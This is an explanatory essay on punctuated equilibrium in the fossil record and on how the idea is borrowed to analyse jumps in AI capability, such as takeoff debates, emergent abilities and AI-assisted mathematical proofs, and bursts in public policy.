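# Punctuated equilibrium as an analogy for jumps in AI capability and bursts of AI policy

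## Stasis and rapid change in the fossil record

Punctuated equilibrium is the theory in paleontology that a typical species stays nearly the same for most of its existence, and that most change in form happens in geologically short episodes when a new species splits off from an old one. The American paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in 1972. In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the name for a theory of public policy, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply it both to sudden gains in AI capability and to the burst of rule-making after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Whether either use is more than a figure of speech depends a good deal on what Eldredge and Gould argued, which is narrower than the popular version, and on how well fossil evidence has since supported their argument.

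### The argument of 1972

Paleontologists trained in the 1960s expected a new species to arise through the slow, even transformation of an ancestral population, involving most or all of its members across most or all of its range. Eldredge and Gould named this view phyletic gradualism in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972). If it is right, a complete sequence of rock should contain a finely graded series of intermediate forms. Such series are rare, which Darwin attributed to the imperfection of the geological record, and textbooks still gave his explanation a century later.

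Eldredge and Gould objected that blaming abrupt changes on gaps in the fossil record made gradualism nearly impossible to refute, because anyone could explain away any break this way. One of their examples is a 1970 study of the fossil snail *Pelicaria*, whose form changes abruptly at one level in the rock. The study's author thought a pause in sedimentation was the likely cause, though he had no evidence from the rocks for preferring that explanation to the arrival of an already changed population from nearby.

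Their alternative came from the study of living animals. The biologist Ernst Mayr had argued that new species form when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range, a process called allopatric speciation. Within a large population, interbreeding dilutes new local traits. A small isolated population avoids this dilution, faces unfamiliar conditions and can change quickly. It counts as a new species once its members can no longer breed with the parent population. Most biologists already accepted this in 1972, when Eldredge and Gould asked what fossil record such a process would leave.

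Speciation in a small, local population would leave gaps in the fossil record. The change happens among few animals, in a small area, over a short time, so hardly any intermediate forms fossilize, and a collector digging anywhere else will find none. Meanwhile, the parent species stays the same. If the new species later spreads into its parent's territory, it appears in the local rock already distinct, and may well differ most from its parent when it first arrives. The break in the sequence is then an accurate record of a migration. Once widespread, the new species is as unlikely to change as its parent was. Eldredge and Gould called the long period of little or no net change that follows "stasis".

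Eldredge and Gould offered two cases from their own research. Eldredge had studied *Phacops rana*, a trilobite of the Middle Devonian seas of North America, whose eyes have lenses arranged in vertical columns. The oldest populations have 18 columns, later ones 17 and the last 15. Someone who looked only at rocks from the shallow seas of the continental interior would see three forms in succession and might imagine intermediates between them. Farther east, in what is now New York, Eldredge found two samples in which the number of columns varied among individuals. Each sample was confined to a small area and a thin band of rock at the edge of the species' range. He concluded that each reduction in columns happened there and that the new form later moved into the interior. The 17-column form had lived in the east for some time before it appeared in the interior, where the sea had withdrawn and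 the 18-column populations had died out.

Gould's example was a land snail, *Poecilozonites bermudensis*, over the last 300,000 years in Bermuda. He argued that the parent stock gave rise four times to an offshoot whose adults kept the shell form of juveniles. The evidence suggests that these offshoots were not a single, gradually changing lineage. Three of them, ordered by age, show a gradual trend in one measurement of the shell's opening, but within two of the offshoots a second measurement drifts in the direction opposite to the supposed trend. Also, two offshoots that lived at the same time, at opposite ends of the island, each had the color bands of the local parent stock.

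The evidence from these two cases is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. Eldredge and Gould conceded that genetic isolation was probably incomplete in both, which makes the offshoots subspecies. There is little shell evidence for one of the four snail offshoots. Eldredge and Gould also granted that fossils alone could not decide between the two views. The paper is best read as an argument from biology that uses fossils as illustrations.

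### Fast in rock, slow in life

Punctuated equilibrium does not require a large mutation that produces a new kind of animal in one generation, but this misconception persists, even among specialists. *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial* (Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith, 2025) reports a poll of 122 people, most of them professional paleontologists or evolutionary biologists. Of those polled, 48% believed that, under the theory, a species' form changes within a few generations. The sample was small and self-selected.

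If a species of snail survives for 5 million years and the split that produced it took 50,000, the split accounts for 1% of its existence. In 10 meters of rock that built up evenly over the whole span, the split would occupy 10 centimeters. If the shell grew from 20 to 30 millimeters during the split, with one generation a year, the average change per generation would be 10 millimeters divided by 50,000, or 0.0002 millimeters. That is too small for any observer to detect among the ordinary differences between siblings.

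Rock does not build up evenly. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated limestone sequences in which the time between neighboring samples ranges from under a thousand years to more than half a million. The longest gaps are at least ten times as long as our snail's split. In the simulations, such gaps can make a drifting trait look punctuated, but stasis still looks like stasis. Darwin's excuse therefore retains some force, since a sudden jump in a fossil series may be an artifact of missing rock. But missing rock does not easily create the appearance of stasis.

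### Objections and replies

Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), complained that Eldredge and Gould had attacked a position nobody held. Darwinism requires complex change to come in small steps, but not at a constant speed, and Darwin thought species probably spent longer unchanged than changing. The reply is that the 1972 paper was criticizing a habit of paleontologists, and it cited as evidence textbooks that presented graded series as the proper record of evolution. Both sides seem to be right. Dawkins's point refutes the claim that Darwinism was in trouble, but not the claim that paleontologists had been dismissing stasis as an absence of results.

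Philip Gingerich described fossil mammals from closely spaced early Eocene beds in Wyoming. Their teeth, including those of the small plant-eater *Hyopsodus*, appeared to change size gradually from level to level. In *Punctuated equilibria* (1977), Gould and Eldredge considered this one of the few strong cases against their theory, but answered that the trend could arise without any species changing much. If new species vary in all directions from their parents and the larger ones tend to survive, the group's average size will rise through the sorting of species, much as selection sorts random mutations. This answer is coherent, although it makes trends a less decisive test than Gingerich had hoped.

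A better reply was to count how many lineages showed stasis. In Skepticblog's *happy darwin day* (2012), Donald Prothero recalls plotting more than 160 well-sampled mammal lineages from the Big Badlands for a dissertation. Nearly all showed stasis, and the one exception was *Miniochoerus*, a small hoofed mammal that shrank modestly. Hunt's *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006) statistically confirmed gradual change in shell shape in a lineage of single-celled plankton. Both sides accepted that some cases of gradual change existed, but they disagreed about how common they are.

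Critics also suspected circular reasoning. Paleontologists identify fossil species by their form, so they will give a new name to any form that changes quickly, and change will then appear to coincide with speciation by definition. Defenders respond by looking for cases where the ancestor survived alongside its descendant, which could not happen if the whole lineage had simply changed form.

The original theory fared worse in the dispute over what causes stasis. Eldredge and Gould had described species as self-regulating systems that resist change, and had relied on Mayr's idea that only a "genetic revolution" in a tiny population could break the resistance. *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), a post on the geneticist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that experimenters have repeatedly reduced populations to as few as two individuals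 without producing even the beginnings of a reproductive barrier. Gould eventually gave up this part of the theory. The biologist Douglas Futuyma proposed instead that local populations change all the time, but interbreeding and local extinction usually erase the results. When a species splits, the interbreeding stops and the change becomes permanent. Another explanation is that species follow their environment. Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015), in *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis as a response to environmental change*, simulated traits that tracked a long record of global temperature, and obtained stasis, drift and trends in proportions much like those in fossils. If they are right, conditions that fluctuate without a lasting trend would be enough to produce stasis, without any special resistance to change.

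Much of the controversy, though, came from Gould's larger claims. In 1980 he declared the standard synthesis of genetics and Darwinism effectively dead as a general theory, and he had written sympathetically of Richard Goldschmidt, who believed that large mutations could start new groups. Readers understandably connected this with punctuated equilibrium. Dresow's *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (2025) shows that the connection came late. In 1972 Gould still preferred to explain form by adaptation and believed that most animal groups had improved mechanically over time, and the joint paper did not require him to give up either view. His ideas shifted in the mid-1970s, and punctuated equilibrium became central to his thinking only towards the end of the decade. By 2002, in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory*, he presented it as ordinary speciation seen at geological scale, so one can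 reject his 1980 claims and still accept the 1972 theory in full.

### Counting the patterns

Reviewers who read overlapping sets of case studies reached opposite conclusions about how common stasis is, so verbal judgments could not settle the question. Gene Hunt instead wrote directional change, random walks and stasis as statistical models. In the first two, a trait's average changes from one time to the next by a step drawn from a distribution with some mean and variance. If the mean step differs from zero, the change is directional. If it is zero, the trait follows a random walk, with no tendency to increase or decrease. In stasis, the steps do not accumulate, and each sample scatters around a fixed value. The Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models, then scores each one on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

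Hunt's 2007 survey covered 251 series from 53 lineages, with 6 to 114 samples per series. The 2015 survey by Hunt and colleagues was larger and also allowed for mixed patterns, such as two periods of stasis with a jump between them. Kjetil Voje published a third survey in 2016, using some of the same series.

| Survey | Series | Directional change | Stasis throughout | Random walk or a mixed pattern |
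|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt 2007 | 251 | about 5% | nearly half | nearly half |
| Hunt and colleagues 2015 | 709 | 9% | 38% | 53% |
| Voje 2016 | 450 | 12% | 34% | 54% |

The figures give little support to phyletic gradualism, and probably overstate even that, because paleontologists like to publish trends. Stasis is well supported but doesn't dominate. Its 2015 share rose to 63% when the count included series with stasis over only part of their length. In nearly half of the series with stasis throughout, sampling error alone could account for all the variation, but stasis became less likely the longer a series ran. The models also have weaknesses. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that Hunt's directional model can overstate or understate directional change when samples are few and measurements noisy, as is normal for fossils.

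The other half of the theory, that change is concentrated at splits between species, is much harder to test because it requires measuring change within and between species on the same family tree. Alan Cheetham did this in the 1980s for *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals with good fossil skeletons. He measured 46 traits and compared nine ancestral species with their descendants. In every comparison, the rate of change within species was indistinguishable from zero, so all the difference had to arise at the split. For decades this was the theory's best evidence. In 2020, Voje and two colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended on how they handled missing data and whether they mixed counted traits with measured ones.

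Hunt tried again in 2013 with *Poseidonamicus*, a deep-sea crustacean, using 51 populations from 14 lineages. Nearly all change along the main axis of shape happened when lineages split, compared with almost none along the second axis and about half for body size. The margins of error for the second axis and body size ran from near zero to near 100%, so it is difficult to conclude much from these results. Even a good fossil record may not be enough to show how much change happens at splits.

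A newer approach, reported by Quanta Magazine (2025) in *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees*, infers bursts from the evolutionary tree. *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) models the change along each branch as the sum of a gradual part, proportional to elapsed time, and a burst at the split that began the branch. The model adds further bursts for splits that probably happened but left no sampled descendants. A statistical comparison then shows whether the data support including the bursts. In tests on simulated data, the method was sometimes inconclusive but hardly ever chose the wrong model.

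Applied to 153 traits in 79 living and fossil cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, the model assigned 99% of change to splits. It estimated that gradual change altered fewer than two traits in 500 million years, while each split altered about seven. Splits accounted for 24% of change in Indo-European languages and 27% in a family of ancient enzymes. The cephalopod result depends on about 111 unobserved splits, and Douglas and colleagues dismiss one large burst, on the nautilus branch, as an artifact of these. Across 11 standard genetic datasets, the evidence favored the model with bursts in five, went against it in three and was unclear in three. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade, 2022) found that episodes of directional change in mammals accumulated at a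 constant rate of about 0.125 per lineage. How much of evolution happens at splits remains an open question.

### What another field can borrow

The easiest part of punctuated equilibrium to borrow is the pattern of long stasis broken by short bursts. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) separates the tempo of change (gradual or punctuated) from its mode (with or without branching), and complains that people now apply the term "punctuated equilibrium" to any sudden change in any system, including education policy. Someone who borrows only the tempo doesn't need the biology, but still needs a series of measurements and a rival model to test the pattern against. The random walk is the obvious rival because it also produces quiet stretches and sudden shifts, and it fits a large share of fossil series.

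In Eldredge and Gould's account, a burst happens when a small group becomes isolated, changes under local conditions, and then spreads, often while the parent form persists elsewhere. Borrowing this mechanism is far more demanding than borrowing the pattern, because another field would need its own counterparts to the parent population, the isolated group and the barrier between them. *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, 2024), which Eldredge co-authored, warns against reading punctuated change merely as a metaphor. The fossil evidence gives another reason for care. Stasis was still accepted as a pattern after the mechanism its discoverers first proposed for it was abandoned, so finding the same pattern in another field is poor evidence of the same cause.

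Applying punctuated equilibrium to AI capability or AI policy raises the question of time scale. The snail's 50,000-year split is instantaneous in geological terms, but the change would be imperceptible from one generation to the next. Calling a change sudden means little without stating how long the burst lasted, how long the stable periods before and after it lasted, and how far apart the measurements were.

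## Whether AI capabilities advance in jumps

People who claim that AI advances in jumps may mean a system's underlying ability, its score on a test or its effect on the world. Any of these can jump while the others change smoothly. Suppose the cost of having a machine do a job falls by 20% a year. One day it drops below the wage for that job, and employers have a reason to switch, although the machine is hardly better than it was the day before. Andy Jones made this point in a 2025 essay about engines and horses: "AI progress is steady. Human equivalence is sudden." Test results can also jump if the test has a pass mark, because a slight improvement can turn a fail into a pass.

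### Definitions

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to AI that transforms the economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Because it is often unclear when a takeoff has occurred, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a drastic change.

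*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a step in capability, or in its rate of improvement, when progress switches to a new mode of growth. Progress can be very fast without such a step. For example, if a quantity y grows at a rate equal to its own square, then y = 1/(c − t), which rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time c. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast of fast but continuous progress, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

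Conversely, Christiano's criterion could count a takeoff as fast even if AI ability never jumped. According to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI might improve gradually while the rest of the economy holds back total output until AI is close to transforming everything. Output could then double in one year without first doubling over four years, which would meet the criterion for a fast takeoff.

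AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a better measure of jumps in ability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by 5 points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the trend, the discontinuity is four years. AI Impacts found a discontinuity of a little over five years in computer chess in 2007.

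### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument for a jump has three premises. Humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically, since the lineages separated only a few million years ago and a human brain is only about four times as large. This small difference led to an enormous gain in ability. And AI research resembles evolution closely enough that developers may also stumble on a small change that greatly increases ability.

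Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 1990s that AI could rapidly surpass humans, and he made a detailed case for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks brain size explains little of the gap in intelligence between humans and *Australopithecus*, an early hominid. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference must come from better algorithms. He also points out that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply falling returns, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. They grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

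Yudkowsky argues that AI capability could jump because an AI that can redesign itself speeds up its own improvement. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process stalls, but if it leads to more than one, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. This argument doesn't require a jump in the fossil record. Yudkowsky supposes that natural selection produced intelligence at a steady or mildly accelerating rate relative to the selection pressure applied.

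The second premise is hard to assess because humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and share knowledge through language and writing. If the decisive step was learning to accumulate knowledge, that gain may be possible only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only barely crossed this threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills from one to another. He also considers the counterargument that the first 1% of sharing brings most of the benefit. So we can't infer from the moon landing how much more a better individual brain can achieve.

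Christiano disputes the third premise in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. He argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or culture, so a simple change that greatly improved these could go unused for a very long time. In his view, AI developers aim at usefulness throughout, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. AI Impacts similarly argues that anyone optimizing for humanlike success would probably at some point build agents with chimp-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat worse.

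*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into two claims. It gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. If the claims were independent, the chance that both hold would be 15%. One reason for doubt is that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of transmission, so culture can quickly become more valuable as other skills improve. Another is that researchers overlook things, as when the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons*. Even so, the post's conclusion is only slightly more favorable to a very fast takeoff.

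Christiano's reply seems to me to require only that developers find enough of the powerful changes early to keep the remaining ones from being enormous, not that they find them all. Critics of the argument also rarely point out that comparing two living species shows how large a change was but not how fast it happened. Five million years is about 200,000 human generations, and only measurements from within that period could show whether ability rose in a burst.

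Few participants in this debate mention punctuated equilibrium. Yudkowsky (1998) did, in a September message to a mailing list about future technology. He wrote that human evolution had followed the punctuated pattern except over the last 50,000 years, and compared it to the history of AI, with its few big wins among many failures. The economist Robin Hanson objected that history shows sudden changes in rates of growth, not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. In a later message headed "Punctuated Equilibrium Theory", Hanson (1998) added that AI researchers had found the big wins early and then found them less often. Yudkowsky thought the objection about growth rates was beside the point, because evolution had sharply raised intelligence itself, whatever happened to population. When Hanson noted that human genes had changed little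 in the last 50,000 years, Yudkowsky replied that a short enough window can miss the big wins, which is the same problem of time scale as in the fossil debate. He largely accepted Hanson's account of AI's past, but expected positive feedback to make even a smooth curve steep or flat. If so, his argument depends little on the fossil pattern. Christiano and AI Impacts argue their cases without the term, although a few recent papers have revived it, including *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026).

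### Jumps measured against the trend

If jumps were common in technology generally, we could expect them in AI without a special argument. Grace (2015) began a list of such jumps for AI Impacts in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*. The power of explosives for a given weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons, a gain that would have taken about 6,000 years at the earlier rate. In 1986, a new class of materials raised the highest temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of about 150 years of earlier progress.

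Such cases are rare. AI Impacts had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and knew of several other likely ones. The count leaves out measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first version of anything, such as the first scooter, would count as an infinite jump. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts suggests one reason is that people spend more to cross a threshold when they expect a big payoff, and the extra cost absorbs much of the gain.

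*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that AI may not be comparable to other technologies in this respect, because computing power has been growing exponentially. An idea that arrives late, when developers have far more computing power to apply to it, could produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Fields that rely on DNA sequencing, which has also become exponentially cheaper, might be a fairer comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare but possible, and the evidence as highly limited.

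The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index by statistically estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that progress on the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 16 around April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. These figures fit punctuated equilibrium poorly, although the paper presents them as evidence for it, because neither period shows stasis and the faster progress did not end after a short burst. A discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the old rate would put one model 80 points above the trend. Doubling the rate puts the best performance so far only 8 points above the trend after a year, and that gain is spread over however many models appear in that time.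 This is a change in the rate of growth, as Hanson expected, rather than a jump in level.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a jump because it is a single model. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put it about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Seven months is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it was enough for Anthropic to restrict access, so a small discontinuity can matter a great deal when the trend is this steep.

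All these comparisons depend on the scale. Grace measured explosive power in doublings, and notes that the nuclear jump would have looked far larger on a linear scale. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the same point about AI. Epoch's index rises in a fairly straight line, while the "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human, curves upward. According to the essay, the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. Hardly anyone believes that, which is a reason to distrust jumps that appear on only one scale.

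### Emergent abilities

Developers often train models of the same general design at several sizes, so researchers can look for jumps in ability as size increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Performance typically stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. On a benchmark of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³.

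An instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design. Google's PaLM kept that design and did better than chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The next smaller PaLM had used about a tenth as much computing power, so nobody knows how steeply performance rose between the two.

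Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word) and earns credit only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). This rises to 11% at a per-token accuracy of 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. Improving per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore adds 25 percentage points, while the six times larger improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11.

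*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general case. A hidden score z rises smoothly with scale s, as z = a log s + b. The test result is 1 if z exceeds a pass mark and 0 otherwise, so the result jumps from 0 to 1 while z continues to rise smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps depend on the choice of metric. Exact-match accuracy jumped sharply on longer answers. When they instead counted how many tokens separated the model's answer from the correct one, the same outputs improved smoothly. Larger test sets showed that small models were already slightly better than chance. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, most metrics showed no jumps. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

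Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave correct answers a higher probability, even at sizes where the usual scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps in multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right, and considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation.

Some critics reject the smoother metrics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, the token-counting measure barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and tracked correct answers poorly. The complaint is fair, since a nearly correct sum may be useless. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to BIG-Bench's criterion for emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would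 get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the cutoff, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Other replies test whether jumps remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' performance during training with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two large multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The pattern remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, or with a continuous measure of prediction error. Loss usually falls smoothly, so the threshold may help predict when an ability will appear, but only once the threshold is known.

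*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even when scored on a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any single token. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, such as word length, changed abruptly at the same point. These results refute the claim that every jump is an artifact of scoring. But they come from small models or artificial tasks, so they reveal little about how common real jumps are in large models.

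*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. There is more agreement about general capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that they tended not to jump. It did find significant jumps on particular tasks, but very large ones seemed rare, particularly when researchers tested models at closely spaced amounts of computing power. Both findings can be true because hundreds of narrow skills can appear suddenly at different scales while their average rises smoothly. Gould and Eldredge explained the steady trend in Gingerich's fossil mammals in much the same way.

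### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved or helped to solve several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and in November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

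Measured by the number of Millennium Prize problems solved, this was a huge discontinuity, but that number can only rise in whole steps. Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven problems, which were set in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years before September 2026, so each new solution represents 26 years of progress at the old rate. Grigori Perelman's solution of that first problem, in 2002–2003, was also a jump from zero to one, and nobody concluded from it that human mathematical ability had suddenly increased.

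A proof is a strict pass-or-fail test, and making many attempts makes the shift from failure to success more abrupt. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, and a program checks their proofs and rejects the wrong ones. If each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the group has about a 10% chance. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the group's chance rises to 63%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is nearly 100%. The agents on Navier–Stokes did not work independently, but the arithmetic shows how steady gains in a tiny probability, combined with a large budget, can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success.

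Some details also suggest that progress came in smaller steps. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge removed the need for that force, with heavy use of AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, settled half of another Millennium problem. The outside experts who accepted the proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on.

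The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to fit into this account. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new, so the proof was probably not the last step in work that others had nearly finished. The fact that a proof either succeeds or fails also doesn't explain why so many famous problems were solved within three months, unless the problems were about equally hard for AI, or OpenAI and others had sharply increased their efforts. To distinguish a jump in ability from these explanations, researchers would have to give successive models the same graded set of unsolved problems and the same computing budget, with credit for partial results. Until then, steady gains and much larger budgets seem the more likely explanation for most of the proofs.

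## Bursts in public policy and in AI regulation

AI regulation can come in a burst even without a jump in AI capability. Punctuated equilibrium theory (PET), which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explains how a government can leave a policy mostly alone for decades and then rewrite it within a few years, even if the underlying problem has hardly changed. They start from the fact that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at a time.

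### How a policy monopoly holds and breaks

Congress and the president can seriously consider only a handful of issues at once. They leave the rest to small communities of specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups, which handle thousands of issues in parallel. Sometimes a single interest dominates one of these communities, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A small set of institutions and groups controls the issue, and a widely accepted way of seeing it, the "policy image", justifies their control. The image mixes fact with emotional appeal. Baumgartner cites tobacco, which Americans once associated with glamour and later with catastrophe.

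While the policy image remains accepted, outsiders have little reason to get involved, and the specialists defuse complaints with small adjustments. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) compares this negative feedback to a thermostat, which counteracts any change in a room's temperature.

A monopoly usually breaks when a rival image of the issue spreads. If people come to see a technical matter as a question of safety, those who had deferred to the engineers feel entitled to a say. Critics who have lost in one venue, such as a congressional committee, can try another, such as a court or a state legislature. Feedback then turns positive, because press coverage prompts hearings, and hearings generate more coverage. In the late 1960s, for example, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime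 act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three kinds of attention was the main cause. When attention fades, the new laws and agencies remain, and policy becomes stable again.

Civilian nuclear power was one of the main cases in the 1993 book. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, Baumgartner and Jones recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), it worked in symbiosis with a powerful joint committee of Congress, which dominated the program from 1947 until the mid-1970s and made many basic decisions behind closed doors. An image of economic progress and technical expertise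 supported this arrangement.

Opponents replaced this with an image of danger and environmental damage, and they found new venues. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's licensing rules did not comply with a new environmental law. Congress voted in 1974 to abolish the commission and give its regulatory work to a separate agency, and the joint committee was gone by the end of 1977. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, list the Three Mile Island reactor accident as a classic focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. But the accident happened in 1979, after the monopoly had collapsed, so it can't have caused the collapse. Along with the changing image of nuclear power, rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity put utilities off ordering reactors.

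### What the theory took from biology

Baumgartner and Jones took the pattern of long stasis and short bursts from Eldredge and Gould, but not the account of how species split, and PET has no counterpart to the isolated population. They instead explain the pattern by limited attention and the rules of political institutions. Most of that explanation comes from political science, including Herbert Simon's work on how people make decisions with limited time and information.

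PET borrowed loosely from biology. In a note, Baumgartner and colleagues describe the biological theory as near stasis interrupted by large-scale extinctions and replacements, and give the early explosion in the diversity of animal life as an example. The 1972 paper was about ordinary speciation instead. Cairney, in *What is Evolutionary Theory and How Does it Inform Policy Studies?*, characterizes policy change in PET as fast, disruptive "pure mutation", which is close to the misreading that paleontologists have been correcting for fifty years. The loose borrowing doesn't count against PET as a theory of politics, but it does mean that fossil evidence can neither support nor undermine it.

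### Friction and budgets

Jones and Baumgartner later generalized the theory so that it no longer depended on a monopoly. Any organization has to notice a problem, agree on what it is and get a decision through its own rules, and each step takes effort. Suppose the need for a program grows by 1% a year. A government that adjusted smoothly would raise the program's budget by 1% every year. If reopening the question takes so much effort that nobody acts until the gap reaches 10%, the budget stays flat for nine years and then rises by 10% in the tenth. It may rise by more, because by then the issue is attracting attention for its own sake. Governments therefore alternate between under-reacting and over-reacting.

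This version predicts that friction will produce more tiny policy changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a normal, bell-shaped curve would. Yearly changes would roughly follow a normal curve if a government responded in proportion to many separate streams of information. Budgets are convenient for testing this because they come out every year and in the same unit.

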